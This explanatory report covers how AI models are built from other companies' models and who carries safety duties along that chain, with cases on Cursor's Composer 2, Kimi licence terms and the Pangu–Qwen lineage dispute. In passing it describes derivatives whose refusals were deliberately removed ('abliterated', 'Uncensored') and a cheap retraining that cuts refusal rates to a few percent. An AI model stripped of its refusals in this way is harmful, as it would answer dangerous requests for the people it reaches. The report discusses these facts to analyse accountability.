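# Safety duties when AI models are built on other companies' models

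## How one AI model is made from another, and what each company can control

An AI language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are usually billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text with words hidden and adjusts the weights until the model fills the gaps well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an internal representation that serves for many tasks nobody trained the model to do. Post-training then uses worked examples or rewards to shape the model's skills and conduct. The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in this second stage.

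Few companies can afford to pre-train a large model, so many start with another company's. The company that made the original is the upstream developer, a separate company that changes it is a downstream modifier, and the result is a derivative model. Wang and colleagues point out that a modifier can retrain a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer doesn't need to know what the retraining is for. This makes it cheap to build on other companies' models, but it also means a company can be responsible for a model while knowing little about how it was made.

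Each company's control over a model depends largely on whether the developer releases the weights. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers send it requests through an API (a connection between programs) and get text back.

### Ways of making a derivative

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. The modifier takes an existing model, called the base model or parent, and continues training it on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) expresses this, in simplified form, as θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D), where θ stands for a model's weights, FT for the fine-tuning procedure and D for the new data. Each of the child's weights starts at the parent's value, and most change only a little, so the child inherits the parent's knowledge, faults and refusals except where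 the new training disturbs them. A modifier can disturb the refusals unintentionally, because training on even ten thousand helpfully answered questions about contract law adjusts the same weights that hold them. The DeepSeek-R1 experiments provide some measurements of how much refusal behaviour survives. A variant that needs less computation leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, which works only with the parent.

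Reinforcement learning also requires access to the model's weights, but it uses a score instead of example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The new model inherits from the original in the same way as in fine-tuning, but the score determines which behavior training reinforces. A score that counts only passed software tests does nothing to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests.

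Both methods normally require access to the model's weights, but some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples, and the developer runs the training without releasing the weights.

Merging involves no training. The modifier takes two models of identical shape, usually descendants of the same base model, and averages their corresponding weights: θ_new = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, where α sets the mix. This requires access to both models' weights. If one model refuses dangerous requests and the other does not, the modifier can find out how the merged model will respond only by testing it, because the formula can't be used to predict this.

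Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer binary digits, rounding it to the nearest value on a coarse scale. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires a server, but about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good desktop computer. The compressed model keeps nearly everything from the original, with a small rounding error in every weight. Nobody knows whether those errors matter for a behaviour that the modifier never checks.

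Distillation is the odd one out, because the new model (the student) can learn from the old one (the teacher) without receiving any of its weights. In the richer form, the modifier records the teacher's full output probabilities at each position and trains the student to match them, minimising

Σ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The sum is zero when the two agree. Suppose the teacher, given a doubtful request, puts 0.6 on opening with "Sorry" and 0.4 on opening with "Sure". The student learns that balance exactly. Complete probabilities like these generally require the teacher's weights, or unusually generous access. In the poorer form the modifier has only the teacher's text, so it sees "Sorry" or "Sure" and never the odds. It collects a great many questions and answers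 and fine-tunes a student on them. Ordinary paid access to a closed model is enough for that.

A student trained on text learns the behavior shown in the collected answers. If the modifier asked only mathematics questions, the teacher had no reason to refuse any of them. If the teacher did sometimes refuse, the modifier may well have discarded those answers as useless data. The student also usually starts from a third company's base model, so its behavior comes from both that model and the teacher.

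Published family trees of models mostly leave out distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, which excludes a student trained only on another model's text. A wider definition that includes distillation is more useful for safety questions, because a student can also learn behavior from text. Even for models that inherit weights, a tree is a simplification. The fine-tuning formula above comes from a scheme where each model has exactly one parent and no generation is missing, and merging breaks the first condition. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-child links. That is far more links than there would be if each model had only one parent, though some of the excess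 may come from how the links were recorded.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, lists 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page. A single base model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 from one IBM model. The largest family by far is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) that the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that daily rate. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Alibaba put the total at more than 300,000, which may include models published outside Hugging Face.

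Most published models are rarely downloaded. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another Chinese summary of the August report, reports that 85.6% of Hugging Face's public models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Some derivatives are among that most downloaded 1.5%. On Hugging Face's list of trending models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own copy of its V4.1 Flash model has 117,000 downloads, and a compressed version by an outside research group, ISTA-DASLab, has 1.38 million. Large companies also adapt other developers' models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters (another word for weights) that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

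### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards on the server

A built-in safeguard is safety behaviour stored in the model's weights, especially refusals. It is copied with the weights, and anyone who can train the weights can change it. A hosted safeguard is a filter, monitor or account check that the company serving the model runs alongside it. Outsiders would find it much harder to tamper with, but it is not transferred with the weights.

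*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a client adds guardrails. Adding a company that modifies the model makes a chain of four, illustrated here with invented companies. Aldine develops an open-weight model, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and also runs its own chat service with a filter and account checks. Brack downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on tutoring conversations and quantises the result. Corvo runs Brack's model on its servers and sells access. Dunmore buys that access for a homework app and instructs the model to discuss only schoolwork.

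| Safeguard | Aldine to Brack | Brack to Corvo | Corvo to Dunmore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldine's refusal training | Passes over; Brack's training then alters it | Passes over as Brack left it | Still in the model, as Brack left it |
| Aldine's filter and account checks | Stay with Aldine | Absent | Absent |
| Any refusal training Brack adds | Not yet there | Passes over | Still in the model |
| Corvo's filter and account checks | Not yet there | Start here | Cover Dunmore's traffic, but identify Dunmore and not its pupils |
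| Dunmore's schoolwork instruction | Not yet there | Not yet there | Works only inside Dunmore's app |

A pupil asks the app which cleaning products make a poisonous gas. Aldine's filter would have caught the question on its own service, but the app doesn't have that filter. Training on Brack's tutoring data, in which the tutor always helps, has made the model less likely to refuse. Corvo screens only for malware and spam, and Dunmore's instruction allows the question because chemistry is schoolwork. The pupil gets an answer, though none of the four companies did anything that would look reckless from its own position.

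Repairs have the same problem. If Aldine finds a fault and publishes corrected weights, Brack has to redo its training and Corvo has to load the new version, and possibly neither will. If the model had been closed, with everyone calling Aldine's servers, Aldine could have changed it for all of them in an afternoon, with or without their agreement.

Some people who modify models deliberately remove the refusals and advertise it. The trending list on Hugging Face includes a quantised Qwen image model with "Uncensored" in its name and 2.18 million downloads. It also includes a DeepSeek derivative labelled "abliterated", hobbyists' slang for a model whose weights someone has edited to remove refusals.

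### Where a duty comes from

Whether any of the four owed the pupil something better depends on law, on contract and on what each company has publicly promised.

Law applies to the companies within its scope whether or not they agree to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives two European examples. The EU's AI Act assigns obligations to companies along the AI supply chain, and a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its "provider", which has the main duties. The revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, to the makers of defective software and components.

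A contract binds only those who enter it. Aldine's licence binds Brack, which accepted it on downloading the weights. Dunmore has never dealt with Aldine, so Aldine's terms bind it only if the licence has a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to pass the terms on to the next, and Brack and Corvo comply. Companies also use contracts to shed responsibility. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe AI providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, keep the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for what results from its use. But they note that in data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to who actually controls what than to the labels in a contract.

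A published policy, such as a promise to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, is the weakest of these ties. It covers only the company that wrote it, and that company can usually change it. Aldine's promise doesn't apply to Brack's derivative, because Aldine isn't the one releasing it. A policy becomes binding when a statute or contract requires the company to follow it.

### The accountability horizon

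A company can carry out a duty only if it knows enough to do so. Cobbe and colleagues coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. Dunmore knows Corvo and may know that the model came from Brack, but it cannot know whether Brack checked the refusals after retraining. Aldine knows roughly how many times people have downloaded its weights.

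Cobbe and colleagues argue that risk assessment suffers most, because it requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it. They conclude that in many cases no company in the chain knows enough about both. They were writing about models that the provider kept on its own machines, and such a provider at least has a list of customers. When the weights are open, the developer sees less of how the model is used, because copies can be passed on without its knowledge, but whoever modifies the model can learn more about it by testing and inspecting the weights. Neumann and Singh doubt that this access is enough, since the filters and other software that a host adds to an open model can stay opaque. *Position is Power* (2025) makes the same point about system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message, since each organisation in the chain can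 add its own but cannot see the others'.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why companies further down the chain don't learn about a risk. The company that created it either keeps it confidential or hasn't noticed it. The hardest case is a risk that comes from a combination of changes. Brack's weakened refusals and Dunmore's permissive instruction might each pass a test alone but cause trouble only when a pupil encounters both at once.

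How people see their own jobs widens the gap. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; journal version 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. The engineers readily acknowledged that their systems could do harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as the job of someone else in the chain. One was in roughly the same position as Brack. He assembled translation demonstrations from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had built it, and he left bias in the output to the next engineer, who he assumed would know about it. He believed the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. Widder and Nafus took this as a sincere description of how the work is organised, not an excuse. With only 27 participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, the study cannot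 establish how common this attitude is, but it shows how a check can go undone even when everyone considers it necessary.

Researchers disagree about how far this can be fixed. *No One to Blame* (2026), a literature review, lists supply chains that cross organisations among the conditions under which accountability "cannot be achieved". Reed and colleagues think the law could divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while still holding the regulated business that uses the AI responsible first. Their view seems better, but dividing responsibility this way requires a record of who did what, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, &amp; Prevention* (2025) finds few standards for keeping one.

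*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to build such a record from outside. The researchers' software searched the public web for news and company announcements about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract every business tie it found, from investment to the supply of models. By October 2026 it had gathered more than 13,000 documents naming about 9,700 organisations. After filtering, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties remained. Some of these ties form chains of three companies. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. When the researchers checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

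The best-connected tenth of the 1,204 companies hold about 85% of the ties that concern models. Some of that concentration must come from starting the search with 36 large providers, a bias that Cen and colleagues acknowledge. It may matter more that about 80% of the ties appear in only one document in a given month, so a single missing press release would have hidden such a tie. Private deals are missing from the data. A company like Brack, which downloads open weights and retrains them, needs no deal with the developer and has no reason to announce one.

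## Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: disclosure and licence terms

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models. Its maker, Anysphere, which most people also call Cursor, sold access to other companies' models before it trained its own. In March 2026, Anysphere released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning in the announcement that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Outsiders worked this out within hours, and the argument that followed revealed details that companies in this position usually keep private, including who hosted the weights and how much training Anysphere had added.

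### From the launch to the admission

Moonshot published the weights of K2.5 on 27 January 2026, according to a timeline on the developer site BestHub. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post gave prices and benchmark scores and credited the improvement to Cursor's first run of continued pre-training. Continued pre-training is further first-stage training of an existing model, so a specialist could have guessed that Composer 2 had a base model, but the post did not indicate whose it was.

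Cursor has a setting for the web address where it sends model requests. A developer known as fynnso on X looked at those requests and found an internal model name that identified Kimi K2.5. The name also contained a date, 17 March, which BestHub takes to be the day Cursor finished its reinforcement learning. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user cited the finding, asked the company to confirm or deny it, and quoted Moonshot's licence.

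Moonshot's employees ran their own check and found that Composer 2's tokenizer matched Kimi's. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the numbered pieces a model works with. Developers often build their own, so two models that cut up odd strings in exactly the same way probably share one. On 20 March, Yulun Du of Moonshot publicly challenged Cursor on X. Moonshot's staff later deleted their complaints, and the company's official account posted congratulations. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, preserved the text of that post. Moonshot wrote that it was proud K2.5 had provided the foundation for Composer 2. It added that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

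Cursor admitted the omission the same week. Aman Sanger, one of its founders, called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss" and promised to name the base next time, in a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

The admission matters because the earlier evidence was weaker than it looked. An internal name doesn't prove which weights a model uses, and another developer could adopt Moonshot's published tokenizer without using its weights. If Cursor's engineers had given their model a neutral name, outsiders would have had little evidence beyond the tokenizer. They could not have run the statistical tests used in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, because those tests compare weights and Cursor has never released Composer 2's.

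Cursor kept its promise in May 2026, when its forum announcement of Composer 2.5 stated that the model used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with Cursor's own continued pre-training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the main changes were in the reinforcement learning. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and added written feedback to the numerical reward. If the model used a tool wrongly, the trainers inserted a hint about better tools into its context and taught it from the corrected attempt. Cursor's product page also announced a much larger model, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI using ten times the total compute, which would end Cursor's dependence on Moonshot.

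### A quarter of the compute

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, answered the criticism with a number. About a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, he said, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. That is how eWeek reported it. The Decoder gave the figure as a quarter of the pre-training, which is a slightly different claim, because reinforcement learning would then come on top. Taking the first version,

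C_base / (C_base + C_Cursor) = 1/4, so C_Cursor = 3 × C_base.

Cursor would have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. It published no absolute figures that would let anyone check this. In the European Union, the duties of a company that modifies a model can depend on how its training compute compares with the original model's.

BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor released a chart for Composer 2.5 showing a split of 85% Cursor's own training, 7.5% Kimi K2 and 7.5% Kimi K2.5. Moonshot made both Kimi models, and K2.5 is a further-trained version of K2. Cursor's share is therefore about 5.7 times Moonshot's. If Cursor counted the same way in March and May, its own training nearly doubled between those months.

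Cursor had a commercial reason to stress the ratio, since it made Composer look less like somebody else's model. But the share of compute is a poor measure of what a model inherits. All 1.04 trillion of Composer 2's weights started at the numerical values Moonshot's training had produced. Further training on code, even with three times the compute used for the base model, might erase a given behaviour that Moonshot trained or leave it almost unchanged, and the only way to find out is to test for that behaviour.

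At launch, Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model only on code, and that it wouldn't help with taxes or write poems. A customer could reasonably have concluded that Composer 2 had never learned any chemistry or biology. But the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published after the admission, calls the starting point a strong general-purpose model and describes Cursor's own data as mostly code. Composer 2 therefore started with whatever K2.5 had learned about other subjects, and it is unknown how much of that remained after Cursor's training.

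### What Cursor tested

Before choosing a base model for Composer 2, Cursor tested K2.5 against two other open-weight models, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu and DeepSeek V3.2. On factual questions about programming libraries, K2.5 scored 83.2%, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, reconstructing a file after many edits and predicting Cursor's private code. Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. None of the three tests covered refusals or other safety behaviour.

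Training then had two stages. Cursor first continued pre-training on its code data, mostly in passages of about 32,000 tokens and later in longer ones, and ended this stage with a short round of worked coding examples. The model then attempted realistic programming jobs in simulated Cursor sessions, several times each, and received a reward for each attempt, with higher rewards for correct, concise code. Extra rewards covered coding style and communication, and penalties discouraged habits such as writing a to-do list and abandoning it. Fireworks ran the model during these attempts, so Cursor sent Fireworks updated weights after every training step.

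Cursor's training changed K2.5 substantially. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for K2.5. Cursor updated all the model's weights instead of adding a small adapter, and none of the rewards it describes would have preserved the model's refusals if other training weakened them.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes no safety testing. It does describe several tests of the model's conduct, including whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question and how it handles interruptions. These tests are useful for an agent that can edit files and run commands, and they resemble safety tests. But the report has no results on whether Composer 2 will write malware on request, obey hostile instructions hidden in a web page, or refuse less often than K2.5. It mentions refusals only in a note to the benchmark table. OpenAI's safety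 filters declined five tasks for one of its models and three for another, and Cursor scored each as zero.

Cursor may well have run safety tests that it didn't publish. During training, it did confine the model's attempts at tasks to isolated virtual machines and filter their internet access. These precautions protected outsiders while the model was being trained, but they aren't evidence of how safe the finished product is.

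Moonshot's earlier report on Kimi K2, the model it developed into K2.5, did include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. But even thorough red-teaming would have tested only Moonshot's weights. Cursor's customers could not rely on the results for Composer 2, because Cursor then did three times as much training as Moonshot had.

### Kimi's attribution clause

The MIT licence is a short, standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Moonshot added one paragraph to the licence when it released K2 in July 2025, and kept that paragraph for K2.5 with the model's name changed. The forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* reproduced the paragraph on the day K2.5 was released.

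Moonshot's clause applies when a company uses the software "(or any derivative works thereof)" in a commercial product or service that has more than 100 million monthly active users or brings in more than 20 million US dollars a month. The company must then "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". The clause sets no other conditions, so it doesn't list forbidden uses or require anyone to test a derivative or publish how they made it.

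Cursor was far below the threshold for users. Bloomberg reported a little over a million a day, a figure The Decoder repeated. But Cursor very probably passed the revenue threshold of $20 million a month. A million subscribers at its lowest price of $20 a month would bring in exactly that amount, and it also had about 50,000 business customers.

Whether Cursor broke the licence depends on a contract that nobody outside the companies has seen. A copyright owner can grant different terms to different customers, and the partnership Moonshot described, which ran through Fireworks, may have released Cursor from the display requirement. The deleted complaints suggest that some Moonshot staff either didn't know about the arrangement or thought it didn't excuse Cursor's silence. Once Moonshot had publicly endorsed the product, nobody else was in a position to pursue a possible breach.

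Before the dispute, Cen and colleagues' map of the AI supply chain would probably not have included this deal, because Moonshot was not one of the companies they started their search with.

The wording has gaps even where no side deal exists. Duan (2025) raised several in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences when Moonshot first used the wording. If a company uses Kimi only to clean up a dataset and then trains its own model on the result, it is unclear whether Kimi is being "used for" that company's product or whether the new model is a derivative work, because the clause defines neither term. It also doesn't explain how to count monthly users when one licensee passes the software to another. Duan saw a wider trend of developers adding their own paragraphs to standard licences, and feared "a quagmire of legal noncompliance". Moonshot changed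 its terms again with Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

### Which licences follow a model downstream

Kimi's clause binds the company that runs the product but doesn't require it to pass the terms on, as a flow-down clause would. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public library of licence texts, reproduces a model licence with a flow-down clause, under which anyone who distributes the model, a derivative of it, or a product that uses either, "including another AI model", must provide a copy of the agreement. They may add their own terms to their changes if they still comply with the original agreement.

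The best-known clauses of this kind come from Meta, Google and a group of researchers who wrote the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). The clauses differ most in how they treat distillation.

Meta's Llama 4 licence requires anyone who makes a derivative available to include the agreement with it and display "Built with Llama". The agreement incorporates an acceptable-use policy, which bans uses such as developing weapons. A company that trains a student model on Llama's outputs and releases it must put "Llama" at the start of the student's name. But the acceptable-use policy restricts uses of Llama itself, so it seems not to cover a student that contains none of Llama's weights.

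Google's terms for Gemma 3 and earlier versions explicitly count a student model as a derivative if someone trains it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly to Gemma. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the next recipient. OpenRAIL-M, the RAIL licence for models, has nearly the same definition and the same requirement. Both count offering a model over the internet as distribution, which matters for a company like Cursor that sells access and keeps the weights. It is arguable whether the definition covers a student trained on Gemma's answers to sort customer complaints, because that student may not perform similarly to Gemma in general.

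Google has since abandoned this approach. It released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, another standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes the weights to include the notices, but it does not restrict how the weights are used.

| Licence | Fine-tuned models | Students trained on outputs | Use restrictions | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Must display the name, above the size limits | Unclear | None | Moonshot |
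| Llama 4 | Covered | Must carry the name "Llama" | Yes, for Llama and its derivatives | Meta |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | Covered | Covered if trained to perform similarly | Yes, and each distributor must pass them on | Google; each distributor against its own customers |
| OpenRAIL-M | Covered | Covered if trained to perform similarly | Yes, and each distributor must pass them on | The original licensor; each distributor against its own customers |
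| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Must keep notices | Not covered | None | Google |

Only companies in the chain can enforce these licences. In the earlier example of the homework app, a Gemma-style licence would have obliged Brack, the modifier, to pass Aldine's restrictions to Corvo, the host, and Corvo to pass them to Dunmore, the app maker. If Dunmore broke them, Corvo could cancel Dunmore's access. Aldine could act against Brack if Brack had failed to pass the terms on. The pupil who received the dangerous answer could not enforce any of these licences. Brack could also comply fully even if its retraining weakened the model's refusals, because the restrictions cover only what people do with the model.

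Even the original developer would find the licence harder to enforce than its wording suggests. A licence is partly a contract and partly permission to copy copyrighted material. A user who downloads a relabelled derivative may never have agreed to the original terms. The developer would then have to rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights.

### Licences that change between parent and child

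All of this assumes that the licence stays attached to the model, which it often doesn't. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It linked fine-tuned models to their parents and measured how the details on each model's page, such as its licence and languages, changed from one to the other. Licences drifted from restrictive, commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" terms, which require anyone who shares a modified version to do so under the same licence.

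The licences call for the opposite. Someone who modifies a model can add terms but cannot remove Meta's or Google's, so a derivative of a restricted model should be at least as restricted as the original.

The study also found that two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If each modifier made random changes, siblings would resemble each other less than they resembled the parent, because they would differ from each other by two sets of changes and from the parent by only one. The observed pattern therefore means that modifiers tend to make the same changes. In an invented example, a parent has a restrictive licence and ten derivatives, of which seven switch to the same permissive licence and three keep the parent's. Only 30% of parent-child pairs then match, compared with 24 of the 45 sibling pairs, or 53%.

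Some of the drift must be carelessness. On Hugging Face, the uploader fills in the licence label on a model's page. The description file for k-l-lambda's *Kimi-K2.5-MTP* is 24 bytes long and contains only a label giving the licence as "mit". The model's name and technical tags point to Kimi K2.5, which has the modified MIT licence, but a visitor who relied on the label wouldn't learn of the display clause. The uploader may have had a good reason, for instance if the files contain only new parts that the uploader trained. The page had no likes, so this case hardly matters, but the same label on a popular model would mislead companies that relied on it.

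The drift figures count labels, so they don't show how many of the changes broke a licence. Some uploaders may mean the label to cover only their own additions. Either way, the next company can't comply with terms it has never seen. The study also found that model pages become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The original developer's warnings and test results can disappear along with the licence.

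*Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that models with fully open licences are losing their share of downloads, mainly to models whose licences come with acceptable-use policies. This is compatible with the previous result, which concerns what happens to the licence label when somebody modifies a model. Together the two results are discouraging, because more downloads begin under a licence with use restrictions, but those restrictions tend to be dropped when the model is modified. About 7% of downloads go to models that have already been through two or more rounds of modification, so the original terms have to be carried over at least twice to reach them.

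### How much a licence can do

Licence terms are attractive because a developer can write one in an afternoon, without waiting for a legislature. A term applies from the first download, in any country, and covers small modifiers whom no regulator will ever inspect. A paragraph in the licence for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese company's model, applied to Composer 2 when no American law required Cursor, an American company, to name the base model.

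Another advantage of an attribution clause is that outsiders can check compliance by looking for the words "Kimi K2.5" on the screen. The clause gave the user on Cursor's forum something specific to ask about, and two months later Cursor named its base model at launch. It is hard to tell how much the licence contributed to this, since the company was also facing public embarrassment. The disclosure is still useful for safety, because if researchers find a flaw in K2.5, customers who know that Composer uses it can ask whether the flaw remains in Composer.

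But most breaches probably go unnoticed. Composer 2 is a famous product, and it was exposed only because a curious developer noticed a revealing internal model name. A bank that fine-tunes a model for internal use, or a small firm that sells one under a neutral name, would not attract that kind of attention. Moonshot's size limits also exclude most modifiers, including many whose products could do serious harm.

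Enforcement also depends on the developer's commercial interests. Moonshot went from complaining to congratulating Cursor within about a day, and it had good reason to, since a successful American product was advertising its model. A developer in that position gains little from suing a partner, and nobody else can sue in its place.

The most serious weakness of the licences in the table is that none requires a modifier to test the model after changing it. Even if Cursor had put Moonshot's name on every screen on 19 March, its customers would not have learned whether Composer 2 still refused what K2.5 refused. A developer could require modifiers to rerun a published set of refusal tests after retraining and publish the scores beside the original model's. The cost would be trivial for a company with Cursor's resources. A hobbyist might ignore the requirement, and someone who wanted to remove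 the refusals certainly would, so it would mostly improve the conduct of companies that intend to behave well. It would still be worth having, because harm in these supply chains often comes from each company assuming that another has checked.

### The House chairmen's report

The Composer case reached Congress within weeks. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote first to Anysphere and Airbnb, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The letter to Anysphere concerned Composer 2 and raised the allegation that Moonshot had distilled American models.

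Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) came out on 20 November. In its foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models with the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove, and argue that models are harder to trace. They write that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" and can keep its original behaviour without any sign of where it came from. They also warn that licence terms are tightening, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

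The most useful evidence is about individual companies, because the chairmen obtained documents and written answers that outsiders never see. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a continuing commercial agreement with one, so no invoice or contract would have shown the connection. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of these models almost immediately but might need six months for one embedded in a larger system.

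Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public model library over the preceding year. The chairmen don't accuse the three companies of breaking any law. Their summary of the Composer case matches the public record, in which the base model became known only after an independent developer identified it.

Their safety evidence is more mixed. They cite an assessment that, for about $4,400, somebody could reduce the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's newest open-weight model refuses from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This finding is serious, but it concerns open weights in general, and refusals are stored in the same way in American models. A model's country of origin may matter for other reasons, such as political slant or hidden weaknesses in the code the model writes, but it is a poor guide to whether a modifier has tested its derivative.

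Two of the twelve recommendations would apply well beyond China: a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models and other components inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. That ban would depend on the inventory, because without one, a federal contractor who switched to Composer 2 on the morning of its release would have broken the rule with no way of knowing.

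## Pangu and Qwen: testing whether one model descends from another

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of having built Pangu from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The group made the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper it posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper lists six authors, but the press treated it as anonymous.

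Huawei's research division replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It also called Pangu the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Huawei had a strong reason to defend the model's independence, because it was trying to show that Ascend could replace Nvidia's restricted chips. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that an archived copy survived.

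Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could have lawfully built on it as long as it kept the required notices. The dispute was about whether Huawei had told the truth about training its model from scratch.

### The correlation of 0.927

"MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. A developer can "upcycle" an ordinary model into an MoE model by copying its weights into the larger design and continuing the training. Yoon and colleagues believed that Huawei had done this.

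They looked at attention, the part of each layer that lets a model draw on earlier words. Attention uses four grids of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices. For each matrix in each layer, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. This gave four sequences per model, each containing one number per layer. They rescaled every sequence to the same average and spread, then calculated the correlation between the two models' sequences. A correlation of 1 means the sequences rise and fall together perfectly.

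Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average similarity score of 0.927 (0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output). Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also produced high scores for models publicly known to be related, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from an earlier Qwen.

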